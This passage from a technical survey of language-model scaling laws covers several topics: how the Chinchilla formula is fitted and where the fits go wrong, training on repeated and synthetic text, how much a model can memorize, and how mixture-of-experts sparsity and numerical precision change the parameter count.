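Adding the same number to every parameter count distorted the fit more, because it changes the size of a small network by a larger proportion. The smallest network had 42 million parameters. As Schaeffer and colleagues went from subtracting about 40 million from every count to adding about 40 million, the fitted exponent α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. The best ratio then rose or fell steadily with compute instead of staying constant. Making large networks look larger and small ones smaller also made the ratio change with compute, while random errors mostly increased the uncertainty. Omitting the vocabulary table from the count explains much of the disagreement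 between Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues. This omission also distorts the fit, since it affects small networks most.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla rule. Their results are good evidence that ordinary mistakes in counting parameters don't make it unreliable. Badly tuned runs or a formula of the wrong shape still could, and they didn't test for either.

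### Parabolas that miss the minimum

Many laboratories find the best split with the fixed-compute method rather than the five-constant formula. This method fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes its lowest point as the best model size. Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek among its users, and show that it can give the wrong answer even when the losses contain no noise.

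The exponent α determines how steeply the loss rises as networks get smaller than the best size, and β determines how steeply it rises as they get larger. If α and β differ, the curve is lopsided. A parabola fitted to it is symmetrical, so its lowest point lies slightly to one side of the true minimum. If researchers centre their range of sizes on the true minimum at every budget, every recommended size is wrong by the same factor, but the exponent relating the best size to compute is still right.

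Czech and colleagues tested parabola fits on artificial losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. They fitted the parabolas at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP and extended the result to 10²⁴. The recommended number of tokens was 0.3% too low when all the networks were within a factor of two of the best size, and 5.1% too low when the range was a factor of 16 either way. With one exponent three times the other, these errors grew to 1.7% and 23%.

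In real experiments, researchers don't know the best model size beforehand, so they can't centre the range of sizes they test on it. If the range is off-centre by different amounts at different compute budgets, the exponent is also wrong, and the error grows the further the curve is extrapolated. In simulations that combined lopsided curves with off-centre ranges, the recommended number of tokens was wrong by up to 35%.

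Czech and colleagues also recovered Meta's results for Llama 3 from a published chart. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At that budget, fitting parabolas to the runs gives a recommended token count about 60% higher than fitting the five-constant formula to the same runs. If the formula is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval: $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

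This comparison is limited because the formula is itself an estimate and nobody knows the true best split for Llama 3. When Czech and colleagues removed the budgets with off-centre or nearly flat curves, the two methods agreed closely, which suggests that those budgets caused most of the discrepancy. Their simulation of the Llama 3 experiment included off-centre ranges but showed only 0.2% waste, so the real runs had problems that the simulation didn't reproduce.

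The parabolas are appealing partly because a program that searches for five constants at once can easily miss the best values. Czech and colleagues propose a simpler search over only α and β. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives the best values of those three directly. On artificial data without noise, this method recovered all five constants almost exactly.

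### Runs with the same number of tokens per parameter

After Chinchilla, many researchers trained all their small models at one fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, such as 20, and fitted a scaling law to the results. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows why such runs can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of data. A better search for the best fit can't fix this, because the runs don't contain the necessary information.

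If every run has k tokens per parameter, then D = kN. Substituting this into the five-constant formula gives

L = E + A/N^α + B/(k^β × N^β)

In most language-model fits, α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the last two terms merge into one:

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, because a decrease in B can offset any increase in A and leave every predicted loss unchanged.

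For example, let both exponents be 0.35. The table gives the excess loss, in nats, that two pairs of constants predict for a model with a billion parameters.

| Constants | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A = 500, B = 1,400 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| A = 800, B = 544 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

No set of runs at 20 tokens per parameter could distinguish between these two formulas, but at 200 tokens per parameter their predicted losses differ by 0.12 nats. A laboratory that has only runs at 20 tokens per parameter can still forecast the loss of a larger model at that ratio, but it can't tell from them whether another ratio would be better.

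Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that researchers can use before training to check whether their planned ratios are spread widely enough to determine A and B separately. Of the 24 published sets of runs they tested, 11 passed and 13 failed. Three of the failures used only one ratio. Most missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, which Kricheli and colleagues take to mean that the split between the two effects is weakly determined, not that the fit is useless. The Chinchilla runs, whose ratios range from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably.

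Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs that didn't follow fixed ratios predicted the losses of held-out models better than fits to runs at 12 fixed ratios. The algebra applies to models of any size, but the advantage could be larger or smaller elsewhere, because these models are tiny and the experiments used one architecture and only English text.

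### Formulas that fit equally well

Many different formulas may fit even runs with varied ratios. The usual fitting program starts from a grid of values for the constants, adjusts each set step by step until the misfit stops falling, and returns the set with the smallest misfit. Mlodozeniec and Frei investigated how much other sets that fit at least as well would differ from it.

They used four datasets: the recovered Chinchilla runs, the Llama 3 runs, a set by Krajewski and colleagues, and the Delphi runs of Held and colleagues. They fitted the five-constant formula to each in the usual way, from 3,125 starting points. Then they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well, and selected those with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two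 extremes by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset. The true range may be wider, because their search could have missed more extreme formulas.

Some of this ambiguity comes from poor fitting. The usual result had a fitting error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value. Using more starting points generally narrowed the range of forecasts, but for Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

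Mlodozeniec and Frei used a method called branch and bound to find the lowest possible misfit. They rewrote the formula so that increasing any constant can only increase the predicted losses. The lowest and highest values of the constants in any range therefore give the lowest and highest predictions in that range. The program uses these predictions to calculate a value that the misfit cannot go below. If a fit already found is better than that, the program discards the range. Otherwise it splits the range in two and repeats the calculation for each half. It stops when no remaining range could contain a noticeably better fit.

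Better fitting may not be enough to remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted a simpler formula, with three constants, to artificial data and found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible misfit that still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute. Repeating this for the real datasets would have taken too much computation, so it is unknown how much of the 14- to 146-fold range would remain with perfect fitting. The range isn't a confidence interval, because they didn't estimate how probable the extreme formulas are.

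The ambiguity is much smaller when expressed as loss. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 300 times Chinchilla's compute, split optimally between parameters and training data, would have a loss of 1.874 nats. With one-fourteenth of that compute, the loss would be 1.908 nats, less than 2% higher. A small error in the predicted loss can therefore correspond to a more than tenfold error in the compute needed to reach it.

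### Whether the formula has the right shape

All these estimates depend on a formula that researchers chose because it was simple and fitted well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) argues that the version with both N and D has no strong theoretical basis and often fits worse than the alternatives.

They fitted a separate curve of loss against training tokens for each network size in the recovered Chinchilla runs. The mean squared error was 7.76 × 10⁻⁵, about six times smaller than the single formula's 4.77 × 10⁻⁴. As they point out, this is unsurprising, because the separate curves have many more constants. But the data exponent also varied between sizes, mostly from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the single formula has one β for all of them. Each curve was fitted to only a handful of runs, so noise may account for some of the variation.

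For a fairer comparison, they held out a fifth of the runs and predicted their losses. A small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D had little more than half the formula's squared error on these runs. The held-out runs covered the same range as the rest, so the comparison doesn't show that the network would extrapolate better. The network also has no interpretable constants. Its best split of compute was almost the same as the formula's, with parameters growing as C^0.48 and tokens as C^0.50.

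The evidence against leaving out the constant E is stronger. On logarithmic axes, the slope of L = E + A/X^α at any point is α times the fraction of the loss that lies above E. Where that fraction is half, a straight line fitted to the data gives half the true exponent. For a model like Chinchilla, where it is about 8%, the slope is less than a tenth of the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted curves to six models from the Pythia series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Omitting E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the squared error by almost a factor of ten. They warn that this can make the exponent less than half its true value.

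The value of E remains uncertain even when the fitted formula includes it. The original Chinchilla fit gave 1.69 nats and the refit gave 1.82, a difference of 0.12 nats before rounding. That is about three quarters of Chinchilla's entire excess loss above E under the refitted formula. This uncertainty matters more in longer extrapolations, because the excess keeps shrinking while E stays the same.

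The formula is also inaccurate outside the conditions of the original runs. As the amount of training data approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, but an untrained network has a loss of only about 10 nats. For a fixed amount of text, the formula always predicts a lower loss for a larger network, but a network that is too large for its training text can overfit and do worse.

### Curves that change slope

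Other formulas allow the exponent to change along the curve. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed one with any number of bends, which they call breaks. With one break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute, and y is the loss or another measure of error. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1, so y − a follows a power law with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f determines how gradually the exponent changes. Each additional break adds another factor with three more constants. Since c₁ can be negative, the curve can become flatter after a break or even turn upwards, as the error sometimes does when a network grows. Caballero and colleagues reported that this formula extrapolated more accurately than simpler ones on a wide range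 of vision and language tasks.

The formula can reveal a break only if the runs extend far enough to show its beginning. Suppose the excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.18 up to ten times the compute of the largest small run, and with an exponent of 0.09 after that. A single power law would fit all the small runs. At a thousand times the compute of the largest one, the excess loss would be about 50% higher than forecast, and reaching the forecast loss would take 100 times as much compute as planned.

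### Forecasts that succeeded

Some long extrapolations of loss have nevertheless been accurate. The best-known is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with an offset to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and reported that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code. It said it made the forecast shortly after training began, without using partial results from the run.

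OpenAI trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4, which is the most favourable case for extrapolation. It also forecast the loss, which is much easier to predict accurately than the compute needed to reach a given loss. The forecast's accuracy is good evidence that there was no large break in the curve over that range, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had found the best split between parameters and data.

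Held and colleagues claim a 300-fold extrapolation for the Delphi models in the title of their 2026 report, *Scaling laws that extrapolate 300x past the fit*. Mlodozeniec and Frei found at least a 14-fold ambiguity in compute at 300 times the largest run for four datasets, including the Delphi runs. The two results are compatible because an accurate forecast shows only that the chosen curve was close to the truth at the larger scale. Other curves that fit the original runs equally well could have been wrong there.

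Later experiments with Delphi models suggest that the largest of the small runs are especially important for predicting the results of larger ones. These experiments concern midtraining, a stage of training that follows the main pretraining. On the web page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, readers can exclude runs above a chosen amount of compute and see how well the rest predict the results at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. With a limit of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP the predictions get worse, and with lower limits the fit breaks down.

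### What outsiders cannot check

The GPT-4 forecast can't be reproduced from what OpenAI published. The report omits the model's size, its training compute and the contents of its training data, and its forecast chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't fit another formula to the small runs or check whether OpenAI left any out.

Hoffmann's team and Meta disclosed much more about their models, but other researchers still had to recover the runs from charts. Sun and Xiao describe the chart they used as the only public record of the individual Chinchilla runs it shows. A chart usually contains one final loss per run. It doesn't show how much the loss would vary if the laboratory repeated the run, how many settings the researchers tried first or which failed runs they discarded.

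Outsiders cannot calculate how often forecasts made by extending these curves succeed. A company can wait for the result before deciding whether to publish its forecast, and it has little reason to publish one that failed. Open experiments avoid this problem but are usually much smaller. Kricheli and colleagues released the trained models, measurements and code from all of their roughly 1,900 runs, but Chinchilla has about 900 times as many parameters as the largest of those models.

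## Why a count of tokens does not measure training data

Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula describes the training text with one number, D, the count of tokens processed. D does not measure how much of the text is unique, how informative it is, or how closely it matches what people will use the model for. A trillion tokens could come from a trillion tokens of different web pages or from 25 billion tokens processed 40 times. The formula assumes that every token is new and comes from the same kind of text.

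### The supply of human text

Developers can raise D with new text only until there is no more to collect. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* that, if current trends continue, training sets will be roughly as large as the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) cite in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* an estimate by the same group that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, so the date depends heavily on which text counts as usable.

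*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth rates of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice as many tokens, so demand for tokens would double each year. At those rates, a stock of text ten times larger than expected would last only about three and a half years longer.

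Most languages already have too little text to train a large model. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, a large web collection contains, after filtering, on the order of 100 million tokens each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough for a model of only a few million parameters.

### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the same text. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with D′, the number of unique tokens that would lower the loss by the same amount as the repeated text.

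They assumed that each pass keeps a fixed share, 1 − δ, of the value of the pass before it. With U unique tokens and R repeats after the first pass, the total value is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

When δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. Their fit gave R* = 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the previous one. The first few repeats are worth almost as much as new text. However many passes follow, D′ can never exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the unique text.

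Suppose a developer has 100 billion unique tokens and makes four passes over them, so R, the number of repeats, is 3. The bracket is then 1 − e^(−3/15.39) ≈ 0.177, and multiplying by 15.39 gives 2.73, so D′ is 373 billion tokens. For 40 passes, R is 39, the bracket is 0.921 and D′ is 1.52 trillion tokens. The table also gives the data term of the loss, calculated with the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used.

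| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent unique tokens | Data term, in nats | Data term if all the tokens were unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.075 | 0.053 |

With four passes over the same data, the loss is only about 0.003 nats higher than with 400 billion unique tokens. The fortieth pass takes as much compute as the first but is worth only about 8% as much.

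The measurements support the figure for four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss 0.5% higher than an identical model trained for one pass over 178 billion. In smaller models, average scores on 19 language tasks also held steady up to about four passes.

The formula is less reliable for many passes because it doesn't allow the loss to rise. The loss sometimes rose in the experiments, for instance in models trained for 44 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer could stop training earlier. The formula also assumes that the developer repeats the whole collection equally, and the total D doesn't show whether that is true. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times made the model significantly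 worse.

### When more passes raise the loss

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as if they were new and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The constant P sets the size of the penalty, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the data. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, while the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, refitted to the same runs, accounted for 58%.

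A more flexible version, with four constants in the penalty, accounted for 99%. Its penalty grows as R^1.675, so doubling the repeats more than triples the penalty. The table applies this version to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens.

| Passes | Data term, in nats | Overfitting penalty, in nats | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
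| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Going from eight passes to 16 doubles the compute and makes the model worse.

When text is scarce, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending most of any extra compute on more passes over it. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend a larger network and, beyond a certain budget, fewer passes. They tested this by training the model that each formula recommends for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They report the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

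| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The models that the two older formulas recommended had reached 18.95 and 18.65 with half as much compute, so a developer who followed those formulas would have used twice as much compute to get a worse model.

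Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken E, A, B and the exponents from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on the same web collection. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the optimum under the older formula also had larger networks and fewer passes.

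This reanalysis doesn't explain one earlier result. Muennighoff and colleagues had trained two models on 25 billion unique tokens with 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model with 27% fewer parameters and more passes over the data reached a lower loss than the one the Chinchilla formula recommended. That comparison doesn't depend on fitted constants, and it used about 300 times as much compute as the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues. The best balance between parameters and passes may therefore change with scale or training settings.

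### Regularization and ensembles

One of those settings is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. It is a form of regularization, a constraint that discourages overfitting. Kim and colleagues investigated how much it could help when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. They trained networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million unique tokens.

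With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest network did worse than one less than half its size, even after the number of passes over the data was tuned. The best weight decay for the two largest networks was about 30 times higher. With weight decay tuned for each size, the loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, towards a fitted limit of 3.43 nats. The best loss with the usual setting was 3.75 nats.

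Kim and colleagues then trained an ensemble, which is a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. Each network was trained on the same text, but with a different random start and order of texts. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 nats that an infinitely large single network would reach. Following earlier theory, they suggest that each network happens to learn different useful patterns. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 nats as the networks grew in number and size. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much unique text to match that.

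That factor comes from several fits, each extrapolating the previous fit's results to infinity. The best ensemble they actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, improved results as much as 3.75 times as much text would have. For the best single network, the figure was 2.09 times. Their fits suggest that the advantage would persist with more text, but their largest dataset had only 1.6 billion tokens, and large developers use trillions.

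Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting constant P by about 70%, which helps to explain the benefit of weight decay. The change also raised the loss of models that made a single pass through the text, so it helps only when a developer repeats the text heavily. When the researchers fitted the older formula to their runs, R* was 7.8 with the usual weight decay and 14.0 with the stronger setting. The value of a repeated token therefore depends on how the developer trains the network as well as on the text.

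### Text generated by models

Developers can also raise D with synthetic text, which a model generates. To test this, Kim and colleagues sampled text from a trained network without a prompt, then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. This method is called distillation, and the first network is called the teacher and the new one the student.

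A student network of 300 million parameters, taught by an ensemble of eight networks, reached a loss of 3.36 nats. The best ordinary network of that size had reached 3.57, and the ensemble 3.32. More surprisingly, a student also did much better than a teacher that was a single network of the same size and design.

The teacher in these experiments learned only from the same 200 million tokens, so its output contained no new information about human text. The extra tokens must have helped the student learn more from the original text. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical explanation in which the student, because it starts from its own random weights, in effect forms an ensemble with its teacher. A larger teacher trained on other text can also supply information that the student's own text lacks, and developers of many small models rely on this.

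Models trained on the output of earlier models can also get worse, an effect that researchers call model collapse. Kim and colleagues cite several papers that found this, including one by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). One reason to expect it is that a finite sample of a model's output will miss some of the rarer patterns in human text, and a chain of models trained this way can lose more of them at each step. Kim and colleagues attribute their better result to mixing real text with the generated text. Their networks were small, so the result doesn't establish what proportion of a large model's training text could be synthetic without making the model worse.

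### Quality and mixture

The quality of the text affects the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, as well as the loss. Bi and colleagues, at DeepSeek, found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. The best split also differed between the collections of text that Hoffmann and colleagues used. For Gopher's compute budget, their fixed-compute method gave 63 billion parameters on their main collection and 73 billion on C4, a collection of web pages, according to Muennighoff and colleagues.

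More recently, Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a much more heavily filtered version of the FineWeb web collection. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, their constants imply a best ratio of 9.3 tokens per parameter for FineWeb and 8.6 for FineWeb-Edu. The difference is in the direction that Bi and colleagues reported, but it is too small to confirm their result. The irreducible loss also fell, from 1.84 nats to 1.69, because the filtered text is easier to predict, so a lower loss on filtered text does not prove that a model is better.

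Researchers have to compare models on the same tasks to judge filtering. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each. They kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and made almost two passes over it to reach 84 billion tokens. Average scores on 19 language tasks improved. Removing documents with overlapping passages left 21 billion tokens, and training on these for four passes did not improve the scores. Filtering can help even when it discards most of a collection, because repeating the remaining text a few times does little harm.

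They also replaced up to half of the natural-language text with Python code, and the average score on the same tasks didn't fall. Scores on two tasks, one of them a test of reasoning, rose as soon as the mixture contained any code. Performance on the language tasks dropped quickly when code made up more than half of the mixture. The tests included no programming, so they didn't measure how much the models had improved at it.

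A small amount of text close to the intended use can have a large effect. Kim and colleagues continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, only about 1.3 tokens per parameter. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 34%. An ensemble of eight such models, which made several passes over the same text, scored 40.6%, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. That comparison favours the ensemble because the larger run kept the original training settings, and smaller batches alone had added four points with 4 billion tokens.

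The best text also depends on the task and the budget, according to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a 2026 survey by Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues. They describe work by Du and colleagues in which choosing relevant examples worked best when the training and test data differed, while choosing difficult examples worked best with a large budget. The choice is harder still when only one kind of text in the training mixture is scarce. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses this case and cites evidence that good text in one language can partly substitute for missing text in another.

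### How much text a model can store

A network can store only a limited amount of information about its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated this limit by training models on collections of facts, such as a country's capital. They had constructed the collections themselves, so they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model had learned. They found about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

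In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by storing them. If a program using the trained network's probabilities could encode a string in 200 bits, the network must have stored the other 504. The researchers trained small transformers on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of stored bits stopped rising.

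The limit averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for models trained with 32-bit numbers. Doubling the precision increased the capacity by less than a tenth. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the strings.

Other measurements differ considerably. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model. It measured 2.0 bits per adapter parameter in one model, which may be too low because training was short. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.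 Capacity in bits evidently depends on what the network has to store and how long it trains.

Even at the highest of these estimates, a model can store only a tiny fraction of the information in a modern training set. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store about 29 billion bits. The irreducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla formula is 1.82 nats per token, or 2.6 bits. If the text contains that much information per token, it contains 39 trillion bits in all, over 1,300 times what the model can store. By the same calculation, the information in unique text exceeds a model's capacity at about 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio of 20.

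The model therefore has to rely mostly on patterns that recur across many texts. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, the loss on unseen passages began to fall only once the training set exceeded the model's capacity. Models trained on large, deduplicated datasets reproduced training passages hardly more often than unseen ones. These results are averages, and a model can still store particular passages word for word, especially those repeated in its training text.

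Repeating data increases D without adding to the information a network would have to store. The 200 million tokens in Kim and colleagues' experiments contain between half a billion and a billion bits, depending on how well a model predicts text in general. At 3.6 bits per parameter, their largest network could store 5 billion bits, at least five times what it needed to memorize the entire collection. This helps explain why it overfitted without strong weight decay.

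## Why parameters and compute are not single quantities

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, so the parameter count N determines both the memory a model needs and the compute it uses per token. The formula covers only pretraining, so C is the compute of a single run. Many current models have two parameter counts, one that determines memory and one that determines compute per token. Their developers also use compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining and for generating each answer.

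### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward step in most layers with many parallel networks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Total parameters are all the numbers the model contains, and active parameters are those used to process one token.

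Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token (Mistral, 2026). news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that a router chooses four of the model's 128 experts to process each token, and that one shared expert processes every token. If the 128 experts are all the same size, they hold about 1.03 trillion parameters, which leaves only about 20 billion in the parts that process every token.

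Sources differ even on the active count. Gerke, in *Large 4*, gave it as 49 billion when Mistral released a preview. The component that reads images has 1.6 billion parameters, too few to explain the difference. For the previous model, Mistral Large 3, NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives 41 billion, counting 39 billion in the language model and 2.5 billion in the image component. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) leaves the vocabulary table out of the active count, as Kaplan and colleagues did for dense models.

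Training compute is about 6 × active parameters × tokens. Mistral Large 4 uses about a twentieth of its 1.05 trillion parameters for each token, so it takes about a twentieth as much compute per token as a dense model of the same size. It still needs memory for all its parameters, because the next token may go to any of the experts.

### Scaling laws for sparse models

Sparsity is the usual measure of how little of a model is active. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, define it as the share of experts that a token doesn't use, which is 97% for Mistral Large 4. They trained models of different sizes and sparsities at several compute budgets, and at every budget the loss fell as sparsity rose. The best total number of parameters also rose with sparsity, but the best number of active parameters fell, which left compute for more training tokens.

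*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports the same pattern for budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The researchers varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the number active fixed. The sparsest models, with 0.8% of the experts active, always had the lowest loss.

Sparsity raises the loss if the total number of parameters is fixed instead of the compute. In a formula from *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), multiplying the total parameters by ten lowers the loss by 11%, but multiplying the sparsity measure by ten raises it by 4%. A sparser model of the same total size has fewer active parameters, so it does less computation on each token. When Abnar and colleagues fixed both the total size and the compute, they found that smaller models did best with moderate sparsity and larger ones with almost all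 their experts inactive.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla formula to cover both counts. They define sparsity, S, as the inactive share of the parameters, and fitted

L = 0.313 + 8.46/T^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 × T^0.170 × G^0.951)

Here T is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward step divided by the width of one expert, so G is larger when the experts are narrower. The last two terms are penalties that grow with sparsity.

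Two models with 2 billion active parameters, the same training tokens and G = 4 take the same training compute, even if one has 4 billion parameters in total and the other has 40 billion. In the larger model, the term for total parameters is 0.18 nats lower and the two penalties together are 0.08 nats higher, so its predicted loss is 0.10 nats lower. The individual terms are less certain than their sum, because the data don't determine most of the constants separately.

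Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of sparse models changes with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* found that it grows with compute, while Abnar and colleagues found no significant change. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the advantage shrinks with more active parameters and grows with more training tokens, so the trend may depend on how a developer divides extra compute between the two. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues that in some conditions adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants and leaves its exponents unchanged.

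Training settings could also distort these comparisons, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the usual rules for choosing the learning rate and batch size are inadequate for very sparse models, in which as little as one sixty-fourth of the model is active.

The best sparsity also depends on the hardware. Under Sarkar and colleagues' formula, the best model for a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP is the sparsest they considered, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive. But very sparse models use processors less efficiently, partly because processors must send tokens to experts on other processors. Sarkar and colleagues calculated that four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could not complete the planned training in five days at any sparsity above 96%. The best model for that cluster was less sparse, with a predicted loss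 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest model's after the same five days.

Total and active parameters also seem to affect abilities differently. Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, sparser models did about as well as denser ones on tests of language understanding and world knowledge, but worse on reading comprehension. They suggest that this is because sparser models use less compute per token when answering, but they did not establish the cause.

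### Numerical precision

The memory a parameter takes up depends on how many bits the computer uses to store it. At 16 bits each, the parameters of Mistral Large 4 would fill 2.1 terabytes. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the version with most of them compressed to 4 bits takes about 610 gigabytes. Other developers have compressed the model to as little as 233 gigabytes, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much this reduces quality.

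In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues treat low precision as a loss of parameters. They trained 465 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and replaced N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number. In its simplest form, for the stored parameters alone, this is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per parameter during training and γ is a fitted constant. If γ were 2.5, for example, a model would keep 99.8% of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 96% at 8 bits and 80% at 4 bits. The full formula has similar factors for the precision of the intermediate results.

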